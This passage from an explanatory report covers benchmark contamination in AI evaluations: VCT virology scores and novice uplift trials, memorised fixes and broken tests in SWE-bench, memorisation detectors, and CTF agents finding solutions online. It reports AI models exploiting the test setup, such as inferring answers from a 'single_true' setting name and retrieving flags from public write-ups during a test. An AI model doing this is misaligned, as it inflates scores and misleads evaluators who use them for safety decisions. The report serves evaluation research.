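The experts' low average is also hard to interpret. The questions may be very difficult, or half an hour may be too short. Some answers may reflect the habits of the question writer's laboratory, and a competent virologist from another laboratory might disagree with them. Expert review should reduce this problem but is unlikely to eliminate it.

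Newer models have continued to improve:

| | Date | VCT score |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists in their own areas | 2025 | 22.1% |
| o1 | December 2024 | 35% |
| o3 | April 2025 | 43.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 48% |
| GPT-5.5, pre-release version | April 2026 | 52.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | June 2026 | about 54% |
| GPT-6 Astra, pre-release version | September 2026 | 57.8% |

The scores for o1 and Claude Opus 4.5 come from TakeOverBench, and those for the last three models from SecureBio's tests. GPT-5.5 was the second model, after Gemini 3.1 Pro, to outscore every expert who had taken the VCT. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that Sol did the same on all four of the organisation's knowledge tests.

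Astra's score leaves out questions the model refused to answer. This correction can be misleading when a model refuses many questions. On a related SecureBio test about human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions and outscored GPT-5.5 on the few that remained.

### OpenAI's test of unpublished protocols

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how the company built a test called TroubleshootingBench. Scientists with PhDs wrote down protocols that they had personally used in the laboratory. If a protocol came from a publication, they had to change several steps significantly. They then wrote three questions about each protocol, introducing a realistic mistake and describing the failed result. After independent experts reviewed the questions, the test had 52 protocols and 156 questions.

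The model must write a short answer, so it has no options to compare and no wording cues like those in WMDP. OpenAI also gave the test to 12 other PhD experts and set its indicative threshold at their 80th percentile score, 36.4%. Only two or three of the 12 can have scored above that, so the threshold depends heavily on a few people. Astra scored 48.44%, or 63.46% after adjusting for refusals. OpenAI believes the test may be approaching saturation, where it can no longer separate strong models, and is considering retiring it.

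Test writers can also use the changes that scientists make to protocols in real work. In *BenchBench-Protocol*, Sivakumar, Singhal and colleagues (2026) compared 96 published protocols with versions that scientists had modified for their own experiments, and turned the differences into 149 tasks. The answers come from decisions those scientists made, so nobody had to invent a mistake. But the original protocols are public, and the scientist's change may not be the only good one.

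### Unpublished questions with published answers

Keeping a question off the web prevents a model from memorising it, but the model may still have read the answer in another form. Suppose a baker writes a test question about a private recipe in which the dough failed to rise because the water was too hot. The recipe has never been online, but many web pages warn that very hot water kills yeast, and a model may need only that fact to answer. The reversed triples in FB15k leaked answers in a similar way.

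Other questions may require a model to combine many published fragments, none of which contains the answer. That would count as inference, though a model that had read hundreds of similar troubleshooting discussions might only be completing a familiar pattern. A correct answer gets the same score in all these cases.

In Zhang and colleagues' study, novices who could search the web but not use a language model scored only 5.1% on the VCT, which is some evidence that the answers are hard to look up. But a novice may not know what to search for or recognise a useful page, so this isn't a full shortcut baseline. A stronger one would be a program that retrieves the most similar published passages and copies their advice. It would also be worth showing models the VCT's statements without the questions, as O'Brien and colleagues did with WMDP's options.

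Three of OpenAI's tests for the Critical biology threshold use unpublished experimental data. In one, the model is given measurements for about half of 411 variants of a well-studied human protein and predicts the rest. OpenAI left the best-known variants out of the prediction set in case their results were already in the literature. Astra scored 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect, below the provisional threshold of 0.60, and it also missed the thresholds on the other two tests. A model can't recall measurements that nobody has published, so scores on these tests are much better evidence of inference than a troubleshooting score. But predicting measurements is a different skill from finding a mistake in a protocol, so Astra's lower scores don't show that it relied on recall in TroubleshootingBench.

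### What repeated testing does to a private set

A private test becomes less private each time someone uses it. SecureBio runs each VCT question at least ten times per model, so testing one version of one model produces at least 3,220 answers. If SecureBio runs the test through a developer's systems, the developer's logs may contain the questions and the model's answers, though not the answer key. A developer that runs the test itself also has the key. Developers can keep this material out of their training data, but outsiders have little means of checking whether they do.

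A test can also lose value without any question entering the training data. If a company repeatedly uses VCT scores to choose between training methods, it will gradually favour methods that happen to suit the test's questions. A separate validation set, like those in the knowledge-graph benchmarks, would reduce this problem.

These leaks are possible but undocumented. The steady rise in VCT scores doesn't rule them out, because scores on FB15k also rose at a believable pace. A better check is to compare a model's scores on old and new questions. Astra scored 57.7% on a second version of the test, VCT-v2, almost the same as on the first. This is good evidence that Astra had not memorised the old questions if those in VCT-v2 are new and equally difficult, but much weaker evidence if many carried over.

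The way testers package private data can also reveal information about the answers. In a retired OpenAI test based on a proprietary dataset, a model had to identify which of five candidate proteins would bind to a target, without being told that only one would. Some interim versions of the model inferred this from the name of a setting in the test environment, which included "single_true".

### Novices with a model at a computer

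Human uplift trials measure how much a model improves what people can do. Zhang and colleagues compared novices who could use several language models with novices who could use only the internet. Ten people without science backgrounds worked on the written tests over two months, alternating between the two conditions. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, worked on long computing tasks, usually one each. They had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks.

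The main result is often quoted as novices being 4.16 times as accurate with models, but 4.16 is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so

0.05 / 0.95 = 0.053, 0.053 × 4.16 = 0.22, and 0.22 / 1.22 = 0.18

The novices were about three and a half times as accurate. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 2.63 to 6.87.

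| | Novices, internet only | Novices with models | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCT | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.2% |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 31.0% |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | – | 25.3% | 32.5% |

The comparison with experts is not quite fair, because the experts had at most half an hour per question and no AI help. The models alone often beat the novices using them. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2%, nearly twice the score of the novices using models.

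The models gave no advantage on one task, a long virology design problem on which novices scored 53.4% with them and 58.2% without. Both groups received the key research paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this turned the task from searching the literature into interpreting a paper. If so, the models usually help partly by recalling or finding the right source. The evidence is weak, because the team also accidentally left out part of the instructions and some models refused to help.

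Leaked answers can still distort a trial of this kind. If a model has memorised a test question, a novice can copy the model's answer and appear to have benefited from its help. Participants can also find answers themselves. On Humanity's Last Exam, novices with models scored 27.8%, while the best model alone scored 21.1%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to the value of working interactively with a model. But participants found questions from this benchmark and one other online, and some of the advantage could have come from that. The team stopped collecting data on Humanity's Last Exam early because its questions had been found.

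### Novices in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the randomised laboratory trial that Chan and colleagues cite. Earlier hands-on studies had been rare, short or limited to ten or fewer people. Between June and August 2025, 153 novices worked alone on basic laboratory tasks in 39 four-hour sessions. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to have access to leading language models and the internet, and the other 76 to have only the internet. They chose the models partly for their VCT scores and turned off the safety filters. Participants received goals but no protocols.

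The main measure was completion of three core tasks, which together model the production of a virus from a genetic sequence. Four people with models (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five people without (6.6%), a difference that was not statistically significant (P = 0.759). One of the three tasks was growing cells, where 68.8% of people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without. That difference fell just short of significance (P = 0.059).

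The models may still have helped, despite this null result. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models could have done anything from cutting the rate by about three-quarters to more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues also pooled the tasks in an unplanned analysis and estimated that models raised success on a typical task 1.42-fold, with a range of 0.74 to 2.62. A larger share of the model group also reached 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

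Still, models that outscored most virologists on written troubleshooting questions did not help novices enough for the trial to detect a benefit. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know what to ask or may not notice a wrong answer, whereas experts write the benchmark questions in precise technical language. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because some skills are easier to learn by watching.

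Wrong advice was probably part of the problem. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' chats and notebooks for one task, which began with a planning step at the computer. The notebooks showed that only 29 people in the model group had used the right materials and method in their last attempt. Twelve people finished the task, so the success rate at the hands-on stage could have been as high as 12 / 29 = 41%. The original rate was 12 / 56 = 21%, which made a lack of hands-on skill look like the main obstacle, but it counted everyone who had requested the right materials, including many who had also requested wrong ones. The analysts also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants.

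Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue more generally in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that lack of laboratory experience is a weak defence, because the simplest route to misuse requires only foundational skills. The trial partly supports this, since more than half of the novices without models learned to grow cells, which experts had expected to depend on tacit knowledge. However, about 94% of all participants failed to complete the three core tasks.

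### Why trials leak less, and what they cost

A laboratory trial has no answer key for a model to memorise. Participants succeed only if their samples pass physical measurements, and in Hong and colleagues' trial the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them. If a model recalls a published protocol and a novice then carries it out, the model has given the kind of help the trial is meant to measure. The internet-only group shows how much people could have done without the model.

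Other weaknesses of trials are that participants know which group they are in and that those assigned to work without a model may use one anyway. Four of the 76 people in the internet-only group reported occasional AI use, though leaving them out did not change the conclusions.

The larger drawback is low statistical power, the chance that a trial will detect a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for completion rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them, but so few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. Specialists were also too optimistic. In a companion survey, *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, a panel of 30 superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virology experts expected rates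 of 12% without models and 27% with them.

Recruiting more people is hard even for a study without laboratory work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) got 527 usable participants after inviting more than 7,000 people to a study of a pre-release model. An even split across three groups in each of four weapons-related fields would put about 44 people in each group.

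Time is a bigger obstacle to laboratory trials than money. METR puts the cost of the 2025 trial at $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million for the VCT and $2.9 million for LAB-Bench. But a benchmark can be rerun on each new model at little cost, while the trial took a team of four more than a year. Developers usually have days or weeks between finishing a model and releasing it. Four new frontier models came out during the trial, and its results describe models that are now well over a year old.

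The trial's organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some of the work and split it into separate tasks, so success would not have shown that a novice could complete a whole project alone. But the trial may also have underestimated how much the models could help a determined attacker, who might take more time and learn to use them better. Participants could work only during the sessions and had just four hours of training in how to use AI, and 40% of those with access to models never uploaded an image for advice.

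METR proposes running such trials about twice a year to check whether the faster benchmarks can be trusted, while developers continue to use benchmarks for each release. Some models would then be in use for months before a trial could reveal a danger. METR considers this delay tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the developer can still tighten the safeguards, but not for a release that cannot be rolled back.

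## Memorised bug fixes in SWE-bench, and how well memorisation can be detected

SecureBio and OpenAI can keep their laboratory questions off the web, but the questions and answers in SWE-bench Verified, long the standard test of AI models as programmers, come from public software projects that AI developers also use as training data. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the test, partly because leading models could recite some of the answers.

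### Tasks made from old bug reports

Open-source programmers fix bugs in public on the hosting site GitHub. A user describes a problem in a post called an issue, a programmer proposes a change to the code, and the project's maintainers accept it. SWE-bench, released in 2023, turns these records into test tasks. The model receives the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and has to change the code itself. A program then runs two sets of tests hidden from the model. One set failed on the old code and passed after the original programmer's change, which is called the gold patch. The other set passed both before and after that change, and shows whether the model has broken anything else. The model solves the task only if its code passes every test.

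Many of the original tasks were unfair, for example because the tests rejected correct fixes. OpenAI had three engineers review each of 1,699 tasks, and in August 2024 it published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified. The reviewers estimated that an engineer who knew the code would need less than 15 minutes for 39% of the 500 tasks, and between 15 minutes and an hour for another 52%. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, found that nearly half of the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django, and that half of the issues date from 2020 or earlier. They already rated the risk of contamination as high.

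OpenAI says that tracking progress in autonomous software engineering is an important part of its Preparedness Framework. A model reaches the framework's High threshold for AI research if it is as useful as a strong mid-career engineer, so a bug-fixing test is an obvious but narrow source of evidence.

Some of the information that helps a model on SWE-bench is a legitimate part of the task. *Cross-Context Verification* (2026) cites a 2024 screening of SWE-bench in which 32.67% of successful fixes involved a solution that was already in the issue or its comments. Brand and Denain reply that people who report bugs often suggest a fix, and many projects ask them to. A programmer working on the issue would see the suggestion too, so it makes the task easier without making it unrealistic. Access to the gold patch would be unrealistic, because the patch doesn't exist yet when a programmer starts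 fixing the bug.

### The February 2026 audit

By early 2026, progress on the test had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a review of the remaining failures, covering the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found material flaws in 59.4% of the tasks, or about 82.

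In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests were too narrow, meaning that they required details a correct fix didn't need. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints. The tests import a function called "get_annotation", which the task description never mentions, so a working solution that names its function differently crashes before any test runs. In another 18.8%, the tests were too wide, meaning that they checked things nobody had asked for. One original fix addressed three separate bugs in a mathematical function, and the tests cover all three, but the model is given the report of only one. Another 5.1% had miscellaneous faults.

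The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. Brand and Denain had estimated 5% to 10% after checking 40 of the hardest tasks. OpenAI's figure could be too low, because OpenAI did not audit the 362 tasks that o3 usually solved.

If all 82 tasks were impossible, no model could score above 83.6%. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview scored 93.9%, a figure discussed on the forum LessWrong in *Claude Mythos System Card Preview*. That is about 30 failures, so Mythos must have passed at least about 50 of the flawed tasks. Some of those tasks may have been less broken than the reviewers thought, Mythos may have been good at guessing what the hidden tests required, and it may have memorised some of the fixes.

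### How a faulty test rewards memory

OpenAI first suspected contamination in its own models when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. Those tasks account for 6.2 points on the benchmark, slightly more than the field had gained in the previous six months.

One of them, Django task 14725, concerns web forms for editing several database records at once. Django had no proper way to stop people from adding new records through such a form, and the task is to provide one. A programmer could do this with a new option called "allow_new", "can_create" or something similar. The hidden tests, however, switch the option on by the name "edit_only", which the task description does not explicitly require. Python stops with an error when a program uses an option name that doesn't exist. So there are three likely outcomes:

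- A model that can't write the feature fails.
- A model that writes the feature correctly under another name also fails.
- A model that writes the feature and knows the name "edit_only" passes.

If two models can both write the feature, the test measures only whether they know the name. GPT-5.2 wasn't guessing the name, though a model could, because the name describes what the option does. In its chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it answers), GPT-5.2 wrote that an "edit_only" parameter was "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2", that this code was an unfinished version of Django 4.1, and that hidden tests would check the new behaviour.

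GPT-5.2 seems to have known this from Django's release notes, so it could have passed without ever seeing SWE-bench. *Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) calls this kind of leak temporal. The model's training data is newer than the event the test covers, so the model can recall the answer instead of working it out.

This limits what two common precautions can achieve. OpenAI recommends that people who publish benchmarks password-protect the files and add canary strings, which are unique sequences of characters that developers can search for in their training data to remove any document containing them. Both measures help keep copies of the benchmark out of training data, but they don't keep out Django's own code and release notes, which nobody marked and which developers have good reasons to train on.

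### Fifteen rounds of questioning

To find out how widespread the problem was, OpenAI used GPT-5 to test other models for memorised tasks. For each task in the benchmark, GPT-5 received the ID, description, gold patch and tests, then had 15 turns to draw out what another model had memorised about it. GPT-5 could change its instructions and questions between turns, and could write the first words of the other model's reply. After each turn, a judge model assessed how much new, task-specific information had appeared and graded the contamination from "none" to "strong". GPT-5 used the grades to adjust its next attempt.

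The questioner knew the answers, so it could have given them away by accident. A second judge therefore checked every "strong" case for hints that revealed too much, and OpenAI's staff reviewed the examples it published. The targets were GPT-5.2-Chat, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. OpenAI concludes that all three had seen at least some of the tasks and solutions in training.

The published examples aren't equally convincing. Gemini received only a task ID and a request for the exact text. It reproduced the gold patch, including the new pattern for checking usernames and the line numbers of the change, which is very hard to explain without memory. GPT-5.2 gave the exact lines of a fix after receiving part of the task description. That part said Django shouldn't query the database when the username is missing. Most programmers could have guessed half the fix from this hint, but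 not that it also covers a missing password.

Claude Opus 4.5 quoted six lines from the astronomy library Astropy word for word, including a two-line comment. The fix in that task was to delete those lines, so Opus had recited the old code, which every model receives at the start of the test anyway. Opus could also tell from the question that the fix stopped an automatic conversion. The quotation therefore shows that Opus had memorised part of Astropy, but it is weak evidence that Opus had seen the fix.

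OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 tasks each model could recite, but *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives such a count for a different set of models. Human experts revealed each task description piece by piece, without showing the code, and checked the model's answers for correct details they hadn't yet supplied. Every model showed some recall on more than 65% of the tasks, even if only of the right file or function name. Each model recalled lines of the fix or details of the tests on more than 18% of the tasks.

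### The replacement and its faults

OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks, 731 of them public. Questioning models with GPT-5 had revealed fewer and milder cases of contamination there, and no model had reproduced a complete gold patch.

The next day, a LessWrong post called *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* urged people not to switch. Its author had audited 100 random tasks. The most common fault was that the tests were too lenient and barely checked the requested feature. In one task the tests were wrong. A program called Flipt had an "is not one of" rule that behaved exactly like "is one of". Flipt's programmers later corrected this, but the benchmark had copied the faulty tests, so a model that wrote the rule correctly would fail.

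The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI then audited the benchmark and described the audit in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. AI agents investigated each one by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher who reviewed their findings judged 200 tasks broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. In an example from The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions specified one space but the hidden test required two. OpenAI put the share of broken tasks at about 30% and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark, without naming a replacement. This happened after mid-June 2026, because The Decoder's article refers to an event in the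 middle of that month as past.

The top score on SWE-bench Pro, 80.3%, is hard to reconcile with the audit. A model with that score fails 144 tasks. The engineers counted 249 broken tasks, but about 69 of these were broken mainly because their tests were too lenient, which makes a task easier to pass. The other 180 or so have faults that could make a correct solution fail, and the best model must have passed at least 36 of them. Perhaps the engineers were too harsh. If not, the model guessed unstated requirements, remembered them, or found them in newer code during the test. The testing firm Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because of this last problem.

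YAGO3-10, a successor to FB15k, and SWE-bench Pro each passed a check for the previous benchmark's best-known fault but failed for another reason. Dettmers and colleagues recommended YAGO3-10 partly because a program that only reverses facts scored almost nothing on it, but it turned out to leak half of its answers through duplicates. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro partly because its own search for memorised fixes found little there, but the benchmark turned out to have bad tests. The correction took years for YAGO3-10 and months for SWE-bench Pro, and OpenAI thinks AI agents now make such audits possible on a scale that was impractical before.

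The leak in FB15k could only raise a score. In SWE-bench, memorised fixes raise scores and narrow tests lower them, and nobody knows the size of either effect well enough to correct for it. This matters for safety decisions because OpenAI treats every test result as a lower bound. That is reasonable when the main errors are poor tools and refusals, which lower scores, but a score that includes memorised fixes can be higher than the model's real ability with unfamiliar code.

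### Four ways to look for contamination

Reciting a fix is one sign that a model has seen it. Researchers also test for memorisation with four broader methods, which differ mainly in how much access they require to the model and its training data.

The most direct way to detect memorisation is to search the training data for long runs of words that also occur in the test. Outsiders can do this only for public datasets. *BenchChecker* (Wu, He and colleagues, 2026) checked six bug-fixing benchmarks against The Stack v2, a public collection of code for training, and found about 70% of the gold patches in it. Overlap checks miss rewordings, however. Angulo and colleagues cite an experiment in which a fairly small model reached the level of GPT-4 after training on rephrased test questions that an overlap check would not catch.

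A second method uses the probability that a language model assigns to each token given the text before it, which tends to be higher for text the model has trained on. The simplest detector, known as Loss, averages the logarithms of these probabilities over the whole text. Min-K% averages only those of the least likely tokens, because a high probability for an unusual word is stronger evidence of training than a high probability for a common one. Zlib and LiRA correct for text that is easy to predict even for a model that hasn't trained on it. Zlib compares the average with how well an ordinary compression program shrinks the text, and LiRA compares it with the probabilities from a second model.

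With a multiple-choice test, a researcher can hide one of the wrong options and ask the model to supply it. A model trained on the subject can work out the right answer, but the question writer made up the wrong ones more or less arbitrarily, so a model that reproduces one word for word was probably trained on the question itself. This method doesn't need the model's probabilities, so it also works on closed models. It gives false alarms when the wrong option is easy to guess, such as the next number in a series.

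The fourth method measures the effect of examples. Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, call theirs CoDeC. When a model sees an unfamiliar kind of text, another example of the same kind usually helps it to predict what comes next. If the model already knows the dataset, the example tells it little and may disturb what it has memorised. CoDeC therefore measures how well the model predicts each item x alone, and again after another item c from the same dataset:

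Δ(x) = L(x after c) − L(x alone)

where L is the average log-probability of the tokens in x. The contamination score is the share of items for which the example made things worse:

S = (number of items with Δ(x) < 0) / (number of items)

Suppose that for five items Δ is +0.30, +0.12, −0.05, +0.21 and −0.02. Two of the five are negative, so S is 40%.

Zawalski and colleagues tested how well CoDeC separated datasets that a model had seen from ones that it hadn't, using models whose training data is public. The usual measure is the AUC, which is the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen seen case a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen one, so 50% is guessing and 100% is perfect. CoDeC's AUC was 99.9%, compared with 89.6% for Zlib, 78.5% for Min-K% and 75.7% for Loss.

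It is much easier to tell whether a model has seen a whole dataset than whether it has seen one item. On gold patches from SWE-bench Verified, Wu and colleagues found that the detectors based on token probabilities scored close to 50% when the model had definitely trained on the project. One of these patches changes a single value in a line of code from "1" to "right". The text before and after the fix is almost identical, and the model assigns both versions almost the same probabilities. CoDeC wouldn't solve this problem, because a model trained on some MMLU questions also got high CoDeC scores on MMLU questions it had never seen.

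### What reinforcement learning does to the signals

Developers now train most strong models to reason at length before they answer. They usually start with supervised training, in which the model imitates worked solutions, then use reinforcement learning, in which it writes its own solutions and receives a reward for correct ones. In *On the Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) deliberately contaminated models at different stages of this process to see whether ten existing detectors would flag them.

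They took six mathematics and science benchmarks and put half of the questions, with worked solutions, into the supervised training of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Several of the detectors they tested could tell that half from the other fairly well. They then gave the model a short run of reinforcement learning on clean questions. In a second experiment, they took four models that could already reason and trained them, as the last step, on half of the test questions with worked reasoning. The table shows the average AUC.

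| Detector | After contamination | After contamination and brief reinforcement learning | Reasoning models contaminated at the last step |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiRA | 89.1% | 80.1% | 60.4% |
| Loss | 75.5% | 61.3% | 58.3% |
| Loss, Min-K% and Max-K%, averaged | 73.4% | 58.3% | 57.1% |

Loss, Min-K% and the similar Max-K% did about as well as guessing after 156 steps of reinforcement learning, which is still far fewer than some published reasoning models have had.

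Contamination raised the model's average accuracy from 38.4% to 47.2%. After reinforcement learning on clean questions, the contaminated model scored 45.6%, while one that went through the same two stages without contamination scored 40.5%. About five points of inflation therefore remained even though much of the evidence of contamination had disappeared, so the model had not simply forgotten the questions. Contamination at the last step raised the four reasoning models' accuracy by 2.7 to 11.8 points.

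Wang and colleagues trace the effect to clipping, which many reinforcement-learning methods use to keep training stable. It limits how far one answer can push the model in a single update. According to their analysis, the limit mostly affects unusual correct answers, which are more common on questions that the model hasn't seen. Training then favours the model's typical answers, and the model becomes about as confident on unseen questions as on memorised ones. When they removed the limit, reinforcement learning lowered Loss's AUC by 2.2 points instead of 14.2.

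The detectors failed on reasoning models for a different reason. Training on half of the questions raised the models' confidence on both halves by a similar margin. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models had absorbed a way of solving such problems instead of memorising particular solutions. If so, part of their gain was closer to learning than to recall, even though their scores on the contaminated questions were no longer a fair test. The detectors also had to work from answers the models wrote themselves, since a developer wouldn't publish the reasoning it had trained on.

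The researchers used small models and contaminated them on purpose. Their experiments don't show that a leading developer has done the same. But developers also use reinforcement learning for legitimate reasons, so it could hide accidental contamination too. The researchers did not test CoDeC, and how well it works after heavy reinforcement learning remains unknown.

### What a positive or negative result establishes

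A positive result from a good detector shows that the model is unusually familiar with the test or something very like it, but doesn't show which. Zawalski and colleagues write that a high score doesn't prove that the dataset was in the training data, because training on similar or synthetic questions can produce the same score. They treat anything above 80% as a warning, but note that unseen datasets sometimes reach 60% if their items have little in common. They therefore recommend comparing several models on the same dataset.

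*Structural Chain-of-Thought* (Senatorov, Vafin and colleagues, 2026) used CoDeC to compare two models on the mathematics benchmark MATH. Qwen3-4B scored 45.9%, while an older model whose training data predates the benchmark scored 14.9%. The paper concludes that recall is enough to solve much of the test set. The gap is a good reason to suspect that Qwen3-4B was exposed to MATH, but CoDeC doesn't check whether a model can produce an answer, so it can't support a claim about how many questions recall would solve.

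A negative result shows only that one method, with the access it had, found nothing. Overlap checks miss paraphrases, and Wang and colleagues' contaminated reasoning models would have passed most of the probability tests. Questioning a model can reveal memorisation but can't rule it out. Angulo and colleagues argue that for closed models the honest answer to "was this test in the training data?" is often "unknown".

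Benchmark makers often compare models' successful fixes with the gold patches. *DDBench* (2026), a test of debugging on systems that run across several computers, reports that of 204 successful fixes, 44 shared no line with the gold patch and only 38 were logically equivalent to it without being identical. It found no strong evidence of memorisation, but notes that the comparison can't rule it out. *SWE Atlas* (2026) reports a similar check with a similar caveat. Wu and colleagues explain why such comparisons are weak evidence for or against memorisation. Two competent programmers may write the same short fix independently, and the quickest fixes in SWE-bench Verified change only five lines on average. A model may also remember the idea behind a fix and express it in different code.

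### Reciting a fix and needing it

A model that can recite a gold patch might have fixed the bug without it, since most of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified are easy and the strongest models now do much harder work. To learn whether memory made the difference, researchers have to make memory less useful and see whether the score falls.

Chen and colleagues did this by disguising the code and rewording the issue, while keeping the bug and the hidden tests the same. They consistently replaced the project's own names, so that Django's "QuerySet" might become "LedgerSuite". They also reordered the functions within files and rewrote the code around the bug without changing what it did.

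| Model and tasks | Original | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1, SWE-bench Verified | 44.6% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, SWE-bench Verified | 46.8% | 35.6% |
| DeepSeek-v4-Flash, SWE-bench Verified | 72.8% | 66.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite, 300 tasks with the strongest signs of recall | 56.7% | 42.3% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, 110 tasks newer than the model | 17.3% | 17.3% |

Rewording only the issue made almost no difference, while changing only the names lowered scores by 6.0 to 7.4 points. The models also had to search more. On one Django task, a model took 37 actions with the original code and 217 with the disguised version to reach the same fix.

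These drops are much smaller than would be expected from models that recalled something about most of the tasks. Even GPT-5.4-mini kept about three-quarters of its score when the code looked unfamiliar. But memory could contribute more than the drops show, because a model that recognises the bug from its description may still remember how to fix it.

It could also be smaller, because names help explain what code does, and an engineer would struggle too if "QuerySet" turned into "LedgerSuite". The newer tasks are supposed to control for this, since the model can't have memorised their fixes and its score didn't fall when they were disguised. But 17.3% of 110 is only 19 tasks. If disguise had lowered the score as much there as on SWE-bench Verified, the model would have solved four or five fewer, and chance could easily hide a drop that small. Disguise also removes some of the benefit of the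 model's general familiarity with Django, which would be useful to anyone who asked it for help with Django.

Wu and colleagues left the code unchanged. To test whether a model had trained on a project, they asked it to complete lines with rare and unpredictable names. Every closed model they analysed appeared to have trained on all of the projects. They then counted a task as contaminated if its gold patch was still in the project's code at the model's training cutoff. Without those tasks, the ten best entries on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard of October 2025 lost up to 11.8% of their scores, enough to lower a score of 75% to about 66%. The loss was more than 20% on tasks that take an engineer one to four hours, though the whole benchmark has only about 40 of these. Across generations of models, the loss shrank from 42.5% in 2023 to 5.2% in 2025.

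The trend suggests that newer models depend less on having seen the fix. The size of the loss is harder to interpret. Most of the bugs are older than the models' training cutoffs, so the "clean" tasks are largely ones whose fixes somebody later removed or rewrote. Code that needs rewriting so soon may be harder to repair, and a model would then do worse on it whether or not it had memorised other fixes.

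Some developers remove suspicious tasks from their own results. *SWE-bench*, a set of notes on Anthropic's report about Claude Mythos Preview, describes a filter that discards a task for every model if any model's answer shows signs of memorisation. At the reference setting, the filter removed 8% to 15% of the tasks, and Mythos's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 shrank by at most 3.5 points. On SWE-bench Verified, most of the lead of about 13 points remained. Anthropic said that the later Claude Opus 4.7 also kept its lead over its predecessor without the suspicious tasks. But *Incomparable SWE-bench Pro Scores* criticises the company for publishing only the full SWE-bench Pro score of 64.3%, not the filtered one. Readers couldn't tell how much of Opus 4.7's 5.7-point lead over GPT-5.5, which had scored 58.6%, came from tasks that Anthropic itself had flagged.

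## Agents that find the answer during the test

Solution contamination occurs when a model finds the answer while taking the test. It became a practical problem once evaluators began testing agents, which can search the web, install software and read files in their environment. Tests of hacking ability are especially vulnerable because many reuse old competition puzzles whose solutions are public.

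### Capture-the-flag tasks

In a capture-the-flag (CTF) competition, teams attack deliberately flawed software or analyze files to find a hidden string called the flag. The puzzles suit AI benchmarks because a program can check an answer by comparing it with the flag.

*Cybench* (Zhang, Perry and colleagues, 2024) collected 40 such tasks from four competitions for professionals. One is a login page that asks for a username, a password and several one-time codes. The model gets a copy of the site's source code and has to notice two mistakes. One file contains the username and password, and another checks the one-time codes so loosely that it accepts a value that isn't a code. The model then uses both mistakes against the running site to get the flag. The copy contains only a dummy flag, so the model can't read the real one from the files.

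Cybench measures a task's difficulty by how long the fastest human team took to solve it, which ranged from 2 minutes to almost 25 hours. Without hints, the models tested in 2024 solved no task that had taken the fastest team longer than 11 minutes.

After a competition, players and organisers often post write-ups that explain the solutions and sometimes include the flags. A model can read a write-up in training and recall it later, or an agent can find it online during the test. To reduce the risk of recall, the Cybench team chose tasks from 2022 to 2024, nearly half of them newer than the training data of all but one of the models they tested. This protection weakens as developers train new models on newer web pages, and it doesn't stop an agent from finding write-ups online. As CAISI points out, a solution can leak during a test even if the benchmark is newer than the model.

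Cybench's original scoring rule made searching even more effective. An agent passed if the flag appeared in the output of any of its commands, even if it never submitted the flag. An agent that downloaded a write-up containing the flag would therefore have passed immediately.

### What web search adds to a score

In *CTFusion*, Lee, Bae and Yun (2026) measured how much web search helps a hacking agent. They ran an existing agent with three models on 180 tasks from NYU CTF Bench, a collection of puzzles from 2017 to 2023. The agent's average success rate was 12.59% without web search and 24.07% with it.

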